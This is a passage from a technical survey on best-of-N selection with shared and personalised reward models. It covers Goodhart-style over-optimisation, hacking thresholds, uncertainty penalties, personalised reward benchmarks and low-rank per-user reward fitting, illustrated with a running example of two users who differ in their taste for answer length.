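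| Variance of common part | Common share | ρ, perfect common score | ρ, noisy score | Best-of-16 gain, perfect common score | Best-of-16 gain, oracle selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 3.53 | 3.95 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 1.97 |
| 0.04 | 4% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 1.80 |

The oracle's gain hardly changes between the last two rows, but the perfect common score's gain falls by more than half. The noisy score does even worse, because its errors stay the same size while the differences it should measure get smaller. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the correlation between a score and its target as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the target. In the table, this correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.71 and then to 0.37. Multiplying it by the square root of the common share gives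 the noisy score's ρ.

Creative writing may already be near the bottom of the table. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when annotators agree at near-chance rates on the writing of frontier models, a majority vote reflects who happened to be in the sample rather than a stable consensus. A small common share would produce near-chance agreement, but so would annotators who barely cared about the difference.

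Selecting responses by a score also makes that score less useful for any later selection. A correlation of 0.45 between score and value to the user across all responses falls to 0.19 among the top-scoring sixteenth, because these responses have similar scores but still vary widely in value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that in the normal case this correlation goes to zero as the cut-off rises. The true goal can still keep rising as long as it varies more than the error does, an outcome the paper calls "benign".

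So far the score has been neutral about personal taste, but a real score may not be. If most annotators like detail, the score rewards detail, which lowers ρ for Mara because she prefers short answers. Her ρ becomes negative when this difference in taste outweighs the preferences she shares with everyone else. If the score equalled the average utility of all users, users would still gain on average even if some lost, which is one reason to use shared scores.

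### Where the normal model fails

The wine question breaks the normality assumption because it has only two kinds of response. Say the generator writes each half the time, and the concise one is worth 4 units more to Mara. Her utility then has a standard deviation of 2 and her ρ is −1, so the formula predicts a loss of 3.5 units from best-of-16. Her actual loss is 2 units, because selection can only lower her chance of a concise response from one half to nearly zero.

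The value of longer responses varies more smoothly, but it still needn't follow a bell curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) plots the scores that a large reward model gave to 8,192 responses on each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, and the one for the creative-writing prompt was the most lopsided. Because there are few exceptionally good responses to find, M(N) overstates what even an oracle selector could gain.

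The most important assumption is that expected utility is a straight-line function of the score. Under joint normality, a higher score always means a higher expected utility if ρ is positive. In practice, a score can predict utility well over most of the pool but poorly among the highest-scoring responses, where best-of-N makes its selections. Measuring the correlation on ordinary responses won't detect this.

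### When the score estimates its target badly

A shared score can fail a user because it measures its target inaccurately or because the target is wrong for that user. Research on over-optimisation, where selecting more strongly on an imperfect score lowers the true quality of the choice, deals almost entirely with inaccurate measurement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used these to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected with the proxies and checked the winners against the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the gold score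 under best-of-N followed

R = d(α − βd),

so it rose, peaked at d = α/(2β) and fell. They settled on this formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for pools of up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores.

The α term corresponds to the gain in the normal model. For large N, the KL divergence is close to log N and M(N) is close to √(2 log N), so ρσM(N) is roughly proportional to d. The normal model has no counterpart to the β term. Gao and colleagues prove that if the true reward is normal and the error is independent normal noise, the expected true reward rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the score, so it can't fall as the score rises. The fall they measured must have another cause, such as errors that are worst among the highest-scoring responses.

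As the number of comparisons grows, the peak comes later, but it shifts slowly. In their 2026 paper, Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for the plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line. In their theoretical bound, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power.

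#### Finding the hacking threshold

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give the peak a precise definition. The hacking threshold is the strength of selection beyond which the true reward falls while the score keeps rising. If responses at percentile u of the score, with u between 0 and 1, have an average true value r(u), the expected value of the winner is

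∫ r(u) · N · u^(N−1) du,

and the threshold is the N at which this stops rising.

For example, let r(u) = u − 0.6u^20. The true value rises with the score up to about the 88th percentile, then falls to 0.4 at the top. With N candidates, the integral equals N/(N+1) − 0.6N/(N+20). It is 0.47 for a single response, peaks at 0.72 with 7 candidates, and falls to 0.53 with 64. As the pool grows without limit, it approaches 0.4, which is worse than the 0.47 the user would get without selection.

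Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N and some similar methods, the curve of true reward has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the turning point.

They first tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy that matched the true reward except at the top, where they reversed the relationship. Even with only the top 5% reversed, a tuned version of the softer selection rule, which picks at random but favours high scores, got about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once there were around 50 or more candidates. For a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on a gold model's labels, flipping a quarter of the labels in some runs. They then scored 12,600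 responses to each of 800 prompts. The method found the point where true reward peaked in the cases where over-optimisation appeared, but the best setting was to ignore the score when a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout.

#### Coverage and the choice of N

Huang and colleagues explain the same rise and fall by the generator's coverage, meaning how readily it writes the responses that one would like to select. If the goal is one particular response that the generator writes with probability p, their coverage coefficient C is 1/p. Let R be the largest possible reward, and let ε² be the score's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary responses. Up to a constant factor, and for large enough N, best-of-N falls short of the goal by at most

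R · C · log(R/ε)/N + √(N · ε²).

A larger pool shrinks the first term because it is more likely to contain a good response, but it increases the second because rare, badly overrated responses have more chances to be chosen. Since N controls both terms, no value of N keeps both small, and best-of-N can fall short of the best available guarantee even at the ideal N.

Their alternative separates the two roles. It computes a cut-off from the scores, then accepts responses with probability proportional to how far they exceed it. This limits how much more likely any response can become, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as the pool grows. The main experiments used school mathematics, harder mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with pools of 8,192 responses. With the smallest reward model and the Phi-3-Mini generator, best-of-N lowered accuracy on the school problems by 5.6%, while the alternative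 raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N had a slightly larger gain, at 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. Caution about the score therefore helps mainly when the score is poor, and Aminian and colleagues conclude the same about softer selection.

#### Pessimistic selection

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise individual responses instead. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the generator's typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so its error indicates how far to trust the score. The selector subtracts a multiple of this error from each score and picks the response with the highest result.

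When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated answers to school mathematics problems, ordinary selection peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates, while pessimistic selection peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard's mixed reasoning tasks, ordinary selection fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, and the combined score fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. The penalty alone did best there, at 22.1% with the full pool, although the researchers had trained the small network only on the school problems. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first.

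Penalties of this kind work without new labels. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) examines how best to use a small number of expert labels to correct a score before training on it. Typical samples rarely include the outputs that the score overrates. In the paper's simplified model, the generator produces bad outputs with total probability ε, and the score wrongly ranks them above good ones. The score looks accurate on a typical sample, but strong optimisation makes the bad outputs dominate. The paper proposes envelope sampling, which selects outputs for labelling from a distribution tilted toward those that optimisation might favour. In the model, this reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of roughly 1/ε. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery, recalibrating with these samples reduced exploitation of the score, while recalibrating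 with typical samples did not.

### Why these remedies leave the wrong target in place

In the example with common and personal taste, better estimation can raise the correlation between the score and the common part to 1, but it doesn't change the common share. A user for whom 20% of the variance is common therefore gets at most 45% of the headroom.

For the wine question, a million more comparisons from the same 70/30 population would give a more precise estimate of the 0.069 score gap, but the detailed response would still score higher. An uncertainty penalty doesn't help Mara either. Detailed responses are typical of the generator, and the reward model was trained on many of them, so their penalty is small. The penalty can even hurt someone with a rare taste, because the response that suits them may be unusual and therefore penalized more.

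Huang and colleagues' "true reward" could mathematically be Mara's own utility, but ε² would then include every difference between her taste and the score's target, and more data from other people wouldn't shrink it. Khalaf and colleagues' threshold can also be calculated for one person. If every increase in N lowers Mara's expected utility, her best setting is N = 1, which avoids the loss but gives her none of the headroom. Envelope sampling can correct the target only if Mara supplies the labels, and the recalibrated score is then no longer shared.

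The experiments on these methods couldn't have revealed that a shared score was the wrong target for an individual user, because a school mathematics problem has one correct answer for everybody and a gold reward model gives a single score for all users. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested personal writing tasks in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. They found that the responses selected by general reward models stopped improving or got worse as the pool grew, while those selected by an oracle kept improving.

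### Responses that are missing from the pool

Even an oracle selector can only choose from what the generator writes. Suppose Mara's favourite response is a single line with no introduction, and the generator writes it once in 50 tries on average. A pool of 16 responses contains it 28% of the time, and a pool of 64 contains it 73% of the time. The coverage coefficient for this response is 50. Huang and colleagues prove that the unavoidable shortfall can grow with the square root of this coefficient, regardless of the selection method or how much computation it uses.

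Repeated selection and retraining widen such gaps. If each round of retraining copied the selected responses perfectly, three rounds of best-of-4 would match one round of best-of-64. Scores would rise by 2.34 standard deviations (σ) on average, and their spread would shrink by more than half. For a user whose utility is the exact reverse of the score, the average response would be 2.34σ worse. An oracle selector choosing for this user among 16 candidates from the retrained generator would recover only about 0.7σ, compared with a gain of 1.77σ on the original generator. A developer who plans to personalise the choice later therefore has a reason not to retrain on a shared score first.

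Qualities unrelated to the score lose less variety. If tone is uncorrelated with the score, selection doesn't favour any tone, and users who care only about tone keep most of their headroom. Some variety in tone still disappears, because each round trains on a limited sample. If the developer keeps k responses per prompt and the new generator reproduces their mix exactly, the chance that two responses differ in tone is multiplied by 1 − 1/k each round. With k = 10, five rounds leave 59% of the original variety. Real generators also learn from other prompts, which should slow this loss.

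The outcome depends heavily on how much of the original output stays in the training data. In the earlier wine example with N = 4, suppose half of each round's training data is unselected responses from the previous round's generator and the other half is selected responses. The concise share falls from 50% to 28% after one round, 14% after two and 7% after three, and continues to halve each round. If the unselected half always comes from the original generator instead, the share settles at about 25%. The average score would be lower, since the reward model would rank a quarter of the responses second, but a pool of 16 would still contain a concise response 99% of the time.

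## How well do general reward models choose for particular people?

In the normal model, the share of the headroom that a selector captures equals ρ, the correlation between its scores and the user's own utility. Researchers can measure that share in experiments, but they need a stand-in for the user's utility, and the result depends heavily on which one they pick.

### Choosing among 64 candidates

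Ma and colleagues used reference texts as the stand-in. In three of their nine datasets, the task is to write a short text in a person's own style, either a news headline, a title for a research abstract or a reworded tweet. Three others call for long answers to personal questions, and the last three for explanations of why a product or place suits a certain user. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 64 candidates per prompt. Each prompt included a user profile, either a few of the person's past texts or questions or a short summary of their tastes.

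The researchers compared each candidate with one reference text for that user, using a word-overlap measure called ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and adjusts for the texts' lengths. Suppose Mara's reference is "Blot it, soak it in cold water, wash". The candidate "Blot the stain, soak in cold water, then wash" shares six words with it in the same order, so it scores 2 × 6 / (8 + 9), or 0.71. "Dab the mark, rinse with chilly water, launder" gives nearly the same advice but shares only the word "water", so it scores 0.13.

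The oracle selector picked the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L. Four general reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters scored the same candidates. Each model's input was the whole prompt, including the user's profile. The table shows how much of the headroom the best of the four captured.

| Dataset | Test prompts | Headroom captured with 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1,889 | 4% |
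| Scholarly titles | 2,498 | 2% |
| Tweets | 1,495 | 8% |
| Questions: arts | 77 | −5% |
| Questions: lifestyle | 99 | −5% |
| Questions: society | 108 | 0% |
| Amazon explanations | 3,000 | 23% |
| Yelp explanations | 3,000 | 6% |
| Google explanations | 3,000 | 11% |

The best of the four reward models captured 23% of the headroom on Amazon and less than 12% on each of the other eight datasets. These figures are slightly generous because the best model was picked separately for each dataset. Selecting with some models made the results worse. On scholarly titles, for example, the ROUGE-L of InternLM2's choice fell by 0.038 as the pool grew from 1 candidate to 64. The question datasets have so few prompts that a figure of −5% may be no different from zero.

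### A small ranker with a different target

Ma and colleagues then trained a much smaller selector, called a ranker. A language model converts its input text into lists of numbers, known as hidden states, and uses them to predict the next word. The ranker takes three of these lists from the generator, one each for the question, the user profile and the candidate. A simple network with 2.8 million parameters combines the lists, each 3,584 numbers long, into one score. The ranker has no parameters for individual users, so a new user needs only a profile.

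To train it, the researchers had the generator write 64 candidates for each training prompt and computed each candidate's ROUGE-L against the reference. They rescaled these values within each pool to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the ranker learned to tell candidates apart and not to recognise easy prompts. The loss was

loss = (predicted score − rescaled ROUGE-L)².

Training on the same data with the Bradley–Terry loss worked about equally well, so the usual loss function is not what limits general reward models.

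The ranker beat all four general reward models on every dataset. Its choices improved as the pool of candidates grew, but on four datasets they levelled off at around 16 to 32. On Amazon, the published figures imply a ROUGE-L of about 0.19 for a random candidate, 0.22 for the best reward model's choice, 0.27 for the ranker's and 0.30 for the oracle's.

The researchers also fine-tuned one of the four reward models, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, on the ranker's target, separately for each dataset. It captured between 22% and 70% of the headroom, compared with 12% to 66% for a 30-million-parameter version of the ranker. The fine-tuned model did better on every dataset, but the ranker achieved 45% of the fine-tuned model's gain on tweets and 94% on Amazon. Making the ranker larger or smaller hardly changed its results.

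The ranker is also much faster. It scored 64 candidates in about 0.1 milliseconds, while the 8-billion-parameter reward models took 2.4 seconds on average, longer than the generator needed to write 64 short candidates. The ranker's speed assumes the system saves the hidden states while generating. The researchers' code recomputed them afterwards, which reduces the advantage to about 18-fold.

The fine-tuned model is the best evidence of why the general reward models did badly, because its size and input were the same and only its training had changed. An 8-billion-parameter reward model can evidently learn to recognise candidates that resemble the reference, but it doesn't learn this from general preference data.

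It is less clear that either selector learned anything about individuals. On the three recommendation datasets, the researchers gave the ranker one user's data while it chose for another, and the average ROUGE-L of its choices changed by at most 0.0008. The swap had just as little effect on the trained personal reward models used as baselines. Ma and colleagues explain that the generator has already read the profile, so every candidate is personalised before selection begins. Alternatively, the ranker may have learned what the references in a dataset have in common, such as their usual length and tone. Under either explanation, the ranker behaves much like a shared reward model with a more suitable target, and it would probably make the same choice for Mara and Tomas from the same pool.

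Ma and colleagues also use the ranker for reward-guided decoding. When the generator's prediction of the next word is uncertain, they work out which change to its hidden state would most increase the ranker's score, and they favour words that fit this change. On the short texts and the questions, the resulting single response was typically about as good as the one the ranker selected from two to four samples. The ranker may contribute little to this result, because guided decoding otherwise takes the likeliest word at each step, while the pools came from random sampling. When the researchers raised the threshold so that the ranker was rarely used, ROUGE-L rose slightly on four datasets and fell slightly on five.

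### Is selection the bottleneck?

Ma and colleagues conclude that the generator already writes well-personalised responses and that "the bottleneck is selection". Their main evidence is that the oracle's choices kept improving up to 64 candidates. But if all 64 candidates suited a user equally well and their overlap with the reference varied only by chance, the oracle's score would still rise by 2.34 standard deviations. Someone who wrote one headline could have written a dozen others, and the oracle picks the candidate that happens to match the one they wrote.

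ROUGE-L and BLEU, another word-overlap measure, agreed on the best of the 64 candidates in only 12% to 37% of pools, depending on the dataset. Chance agreement would be under 2%, so the measures have something in common, but in most pools the "best" candidate depends on which measure the oracle uses.

Within a pool, the correlation between the two measures averaged between 0.38 and 0.64. If each measure is the sum of the candidate's true fit to the user and independent noise, in the same proportions, the correlation equals the share of the variance that comes from true fit. A selector that ranked candidates by true fit would then capture a fraction of the measured headroom equal to the square root of that share, or 62% to 80%. The real limit is probably lower, because both measures use the same reference and a chance match with it raises both. So no selector could fully close the gap between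 the reward models and the oracle.

The results for the ranker and the fine-tuned model are stronger evidence than the oracle's that selection can improve, because neither had access to the reference when choosing and so could not benefit from chance matches. Although the ranker was trained only on ROUGE-L, its choices also had a higher BLEU than those of any general reward model on all nine datasets, by 20% to 64% on the recommendation tasks. This suggests it learned more than how to score well on ROUGE-L. Still, both measures can miss responses that satisfy a user without sharing many words with the reference.

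Ma and colleagues describe all the references as written by the target user, but those for the three question datasets came from an earlier benchmark, whose creators had Google's Gemini-3-Flash write them in 100 words or fewer. On those datasets, the oracle picks the candidate most like Gemini's answer. If a reward model favours longer answers, its choices would overlap less with these short references, whether or not the user wanted more detail.

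No people judged the selected responses, and the researchers leave a human study for future work. A useful design would have each user write two texts for the same prompt, so that the oracle could select with one and be scored on the other. This would remove most of the luck from its score.

### Pairs that differ in what the user asked for

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that supplied those references, uses 2,830 pairs of answers to test how often reward models give the higher score to the answer that suits the user. It doesn't rely on word overlap. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset of personal questions from people's posts. Each question comes with a selection of the person's earlier posts and a rubric of about five points that the person wanted an answer to cover.

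Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers in each pair. The prompt for the chosen answer listed the rubric's points as things the user expected to see, while the prompt for the rejected answer listed them as things to avoid. Both prompts included the user's earlier posts and asked for an answer that fitted the user's style.

Five annotators then divided up the answers and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers regenerated the answers that annotators found unsatisfactory, in 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. In the final ratings, chosen answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for covering the rubric, depending on the subject area, and rejected answers averaged 1.44 to 1.49.

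In the paper's own ratings, chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, although the paper presents personal preference as the only difference between them. Chosen answers averaged at least 4.89, while rejected answers averaged between 4.30 and 4.72. The largest gap was 0.67 points, for helpfulness on questions about society. A reward model with no information about the user could use these differences to pick the chosen answer more often than chance.

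One published example shows how this happens. A PhD student who is bored with their research asks whether to tell their supervisor. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation and suggests a change of method the student could propose. The rejected answer recommends changing the focus of the research but never says whether to tell the supervisor. Most readers would prefer the chosen answer because it answers the question.

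#### What 76% accuracy means

Gemini-3-Flash had the highest accuracy in any subject area, with 75.94% on lifestyle questions. Among the models that output a single score, the 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 did best overall, with 66% on arts, 72% on lifestyle and 75% on society. The 1.8-billion-parameter version got 49%, 59% and 56% in the same areas, where guessing would give 50%.

In this main test, the models saw the question and the two answers but not the user profile. Ma, Gao and colleagues withheld it because ordinary reward models aren't trained to use user histories. The 76% therefore measures how often a person's preference matches what a model would favour for anybody, not how well the model adapts to that person. A model that recognised the better answer in 52% of pairs and guessed on the rest would get 76%.

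When Gemini-3-Flash had the true rubric and the profile, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This confirms that the labels are consistent, but the test was easy because the same model had written the answers from the same rubrics.

The researchers also tested whether writing style could identify the chosen answers. Simple classifiers that used only function words, or features such as length and punctuation, were right 61% to 65% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but many of the reward models were not much more accurate. The classifiers, unlike the reward models, had trained on labelled pairs from the benchmark. More reassuringly, rewording every answer changed the reward models' accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points.

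A higher score on general benchmarks did not always mean higher accuracy on these pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an average of 72.3 on seven general benchmarks for its 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.1 for the 3-billion-parameter one. Both averaged about 67% on the personalised pairs.

#### Raw profiles and inferred rubrics

Adding the user's earlier posts to the input made general reward models less accurate. Old posts contain little direct information about the current question, and a model trained on prompts and responses without such history may treat the posts as part of what the answer should address. If Mara's earlier posts ask about bicycle repair and tax, the model has to infer that the relevant pattern is her impatience with long answers.

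Ma, Gao and colleagues gave that job to a separate language model, which they call a planner. They trained it on other LaMP-QA questions to read a question and a profile and write the rubric. At test time, the reward model scored each answer alongside the predicted rubric:

score = RM(question, predicted rubric, answer).

This consistently recovered the accuracy lost with raw profiles, and often raised it above the level without a profile. A reward model can evidently use a short statement of what the user probably wants more easily than the history behind it.

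It is uncertain how much of the benefit comes from information about the user, because the comparison tested reward models given no profile, a raw profile or a predicted rubric, but did not include a planner given only the question. Such a planner could still predict that someone asking about a supervisor wants advice on talking to them, which would help a reward model without giving it any information about the user.

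The researchers trained five kinds of reward model to use profiles, using two sizes of Llama model. Profiles improved 12 of 15 results with the 8-billion-parameter model but only 5 of 15 with the 3-billion-parameter one.

### Does accuracy on pairs predict performance on pools?

InternLM2-7B and Skywork-Reward-V2-8B appear in both studies, and their results seem to conflict. InternLM2-7B averaged 71% on the personalised pairs, which would correspond to a ρ of about 0.61 if each pair were two random candidates. But on questions from the same dataset, neither model's choice from 64 candidates had a higher ROUGE-L than a single sample.

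However, the two answers in each pair differ much more than the candidates in an ordinary pool, which all come from the same prompt, because one answer covers the user's points and the other was written to avoid them. The measures also differ, since a candidate can cover every point in Gemini's answer while sharing few of its words.

Ma, Gao and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers predicts how well it selects from a larger pool. Six reward models each selected from 16 answers generated by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. A larger language model then judged how well each selected answer covered the user's rubric. The rank correlation between accuracy on the pairs and these judgments was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. Ma, Gao and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts downstream performance much better.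 With only six models, however, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Much of the weakness in the correlation comes from one model, InternLM2's 1.8-billion-parameter version, which was the least accurate of the six on the pairs but the second best at selecting from the pools. Without it, the correlation would be 0.7. The paper argues that its rankings are reliable because each model's accuracy comes from hundreds of pairs. That makes the accuracies precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

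In the same experiment, however, all six general reward models improved on the generator alone. The generator averaged 0.136 on rubric coverage, and selection by each reward model raised this to between 0.179 and 0.226. A shared score helps most when the generator is weak, and this one is much weaker than the 7-billion-parameter generator in the other study.

Training the generator on the scores was riskier. The researchers used reinforcement learning with no penalty for moving away from the original generator. Average coverage rose to about 0.33 with the two smaller InternLM2 reward models but fell below its starting level, to 0.093 and 0.077, with two of the others.

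### Scores where people disagree

Neither study has several people judge the same response for themselves. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected such judgements for 50 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a slogan or a metaphor. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 responses, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs. The researchers then checked how well six reward models' scores tracked the average human judgement.

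Across all 500 pairs, the rank correlation between the gap in scores and the average preference ranged from 0.05 to 0.40 for the six reward models. It was lower on the 60% of pairs that people disagreed about most, dropping from 0.40 to about 0.15 for the best model, a Tulu 3 model, and from 0.16 to nearly zero for a Skywork model.

Some of this drop would occur even if the reward models were equally good on every pair. When people are split, the average preference is close to zero, so there is less variation to predict and a larger share of it is sampling noise. If half the variation in the averages were noise, a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only 0.71.

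The low correlations on the full set are harder to explain away, because most of the 56 ordinary language models in the same test did better than five of the six reward models using only a measure of how predictable each response was. So on open-ended prompts, these reward models were poor even at estimating what people like on average. None of the correlations is for a single person, since the target is the average of 25 people.

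The study is better known for its claim that language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts, which would leave a selector with little to choose from. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute that claim but not the results on reward models. Jiang and colleagues reported that responses to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two main clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the request to 15 newer models, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river, and the rest used many other images. A pool of 16 responses drawn from that mixture would contain at least one without a river 97% of the time. A pool from a single model might not, because a few models produced most of the variety.

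### Simulated users

Real judgements are expensive, so some researchers simulate the users. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, all from strong language models, so that the choice would depend more on taste than on quality. They then built each user from ten existing reward models. The utility of response y to prompt x for user i is

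R_i(x, y) = w_i1 · RM_1(x, y) + … + w_i10 · RM_10(x, y),

where the weights are random, never negative and add up to 1. A setting controls how uneven the weights are. At one extreme, each user copies a single reward model, and at the other, all users share the average of the ten.

These simulated users disagree with each other more than users created the common way, which is to give a reward model a description of a person and have it score responses on that person's behalf. Among 1,000 simulated users, a majority preferred the same response on only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for users based on descriptions. The simulated users' answers to opinion surveys also came close to the distribution of answers in the US population, scoring 0.839 out of 1. That test compares whole populations, so it doesn't show that any simulated user resembles a real person.

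The formula also can't represent some people's preferences. If all ten reward models score the detailed response to the wine question above the concise one, every weighted average of them does too, so no choice of weights produces a user who prefers the concise one, as Mara does. The weights also can't create a preference about something that none of the ten models detects, such as a family joke or a phrase the user dislikes. And because each user's weights are fixed, the same user can't want a short answer at the sink and a long one the next day unless the prompt mentions the difference.

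Zollo and colleagues offer their simulated users as a way to compare methods and don't claim that they are realistic. In one experiment, they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to five examples of responses that a user had liked, which raised the user's score for the model's new response. Examples that the user had liked least also raised the score, even when they were labelled as favourites. All the examples came from stronger models, so part of the improvement was in general quality. A general reward model would probably look better at choosing for these users than for real people, because the simulated users' tastes come from similar reward models.

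## Does a separate reward for each user solve the problem?

A personal reward model takes the user as a third input, so its score is r(x, y, u). It can rank the concise response to the wine question first for Mara and the detailed one first for Tomas, which no shared reward model can do. But it has to learn each person's taste from that person's own comparisons, and most people supply very few.

### Why users have to share most of the model

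*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds on a frozen reward model that turns each response into 4,096 numbers. A developer who fitted only a final scoring layer for each user would still have to estimate 4,096 weights per person, and each choice between two responses provides at most one bit of information. The training data from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, included fewer than four comparisons per person.

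Training a separate reward model for each user can work when data is plentiful. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets, each with at least 53,000 comparisons and at most eight users, and separate models came second overall. They work less well when each person has given only a few dozen answers. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that separate models needed about 25 times as many answers from each simulated user as a method that shares most of its parameters across users.

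The usual way to share is to write the reward as

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a short list of component scores that are the same for every user, and w_u is the user's list of weights. The reward is the sum of the component scores, each multiplied by its weight. Researchers call this a low-rank model because the table of every user's reward for every response can be computed from two much smaller tables, one of weights and one of component scores. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict what someone will like from the choices of people with overlapping tastes.

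Bose and colleagues' method, LoRe, learns the components and the training users' weights together by minimising the usual Bradley–Terry loss on each user's comparisons. Each user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For a new user, LoRe keeps the components fixed and fits only the weights.

### Fitting Mara's weights

Suppose training has produced two components, brevity and depth. The concise wine response scores 5 for brevity and 0 for depth, and the detailed one scores 0 and 5. With a weight of w on brevity and 1 − w on depth, the concise response's reward is higher by 5w − 5(1 − w) = 10w − 5. Mara's 4-unit preference for the concise response corresponds to w = 0.9, and Tomas's 1-unit preference for the detailed response corresponds to w = 0.4.

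The system doesn't know these weights, so it asks Mara to choose between a shorter and a longer response to each of five other prompts. Say the shorter one always has 2 more points for brevity and 2 fewer for depth, which gives it a lead of 4w − 2. Mara picks it four times out of five. The loss is lowest where the predicted rate equals the observed one:

sigmoid(4w − 2) = 0.8, so w = 0.5 + log(4)/4 ≈ 0.85.

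For Mara, the concise wine response now scores 4.2 and the detailed one scores 0.8. Best-of-N will show her a concise response whenever the pool contains one.

With only five answers, the estimate of w has a large standard error, about 0.28. But the choice between these two responses depends only on whether the estimate is above or below 0.5. It falls on the correct side 96% of the time for someone with Mara's true weight and 68% of the time for someone with Tomas's. People with weak preferences are more likely to get the wrong response, but they also lose less when that happens.

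Better questions can reduce the uncertainty. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, uses the same formula but lets weights take any size or sign, with a penalty on large ones. In the example, this leaves two separate weights to learn. Mara's five answers reveal only the difference between them, because every question traded brevity against depth. To choose the next question, PReF keeps a matrix

H = Σ sigmoid′(w · v_s) v_s v_sᵀ + βI,

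where v_s is the gap in component scores between the two responses in question s, and β is the strength of the penalty. For a candidate question with gap v, the uncertainty is proportional to √(vᵀ H⁻¹ v), which is large in directions that earlier questions haven't covered. Here, PReF would next show Mara a response that scores higher than its rival on both brevity and depth. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

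Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using components learned from simulated users. Each volunteer chose between two responses on 30 prompts, and the first 15 choices set the weights. On the other 15 prompts, the volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The result is valuable because few studies in this field have people judge responses written for them. However, the study did not test responses improved with a shared reward, which might also have beaten GPT-4o's default.

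### Inferred tastes and prototypes

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced VPL, a method that infers a user's taste without fitting any weights to that user. An encoder network takes the user's comparisons and outputs a hidden variable z that summarises them. A second network takes z and a response and outputs the reward. Adding random noise to z during training encourages sensible rewards for tastes between those of the training users.

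VPL is easy to apply to a new user, whose comparisons only have to pass through the encoder, but it seems to make poor use of additional answers. In Bose and colleagues' tests, its accuracy hardly changed as users supplied more comparisons. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, VPL reached 78% and PReF 77% after 5 answers, but after 20 answers VPL had reached only 80% and PReF 85%.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a blend of a few prototypes. In one version, each prototype is a point in a space of responses, and a user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes. Responses score higher the closer they are to the ideal point. Unlike a weighted sum of brevity and depth, distance can represent a user who dislikes both a one-word answer and an essay. In another version, the prototypes depend on the prompt, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is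 a special case of the low-rank formula.

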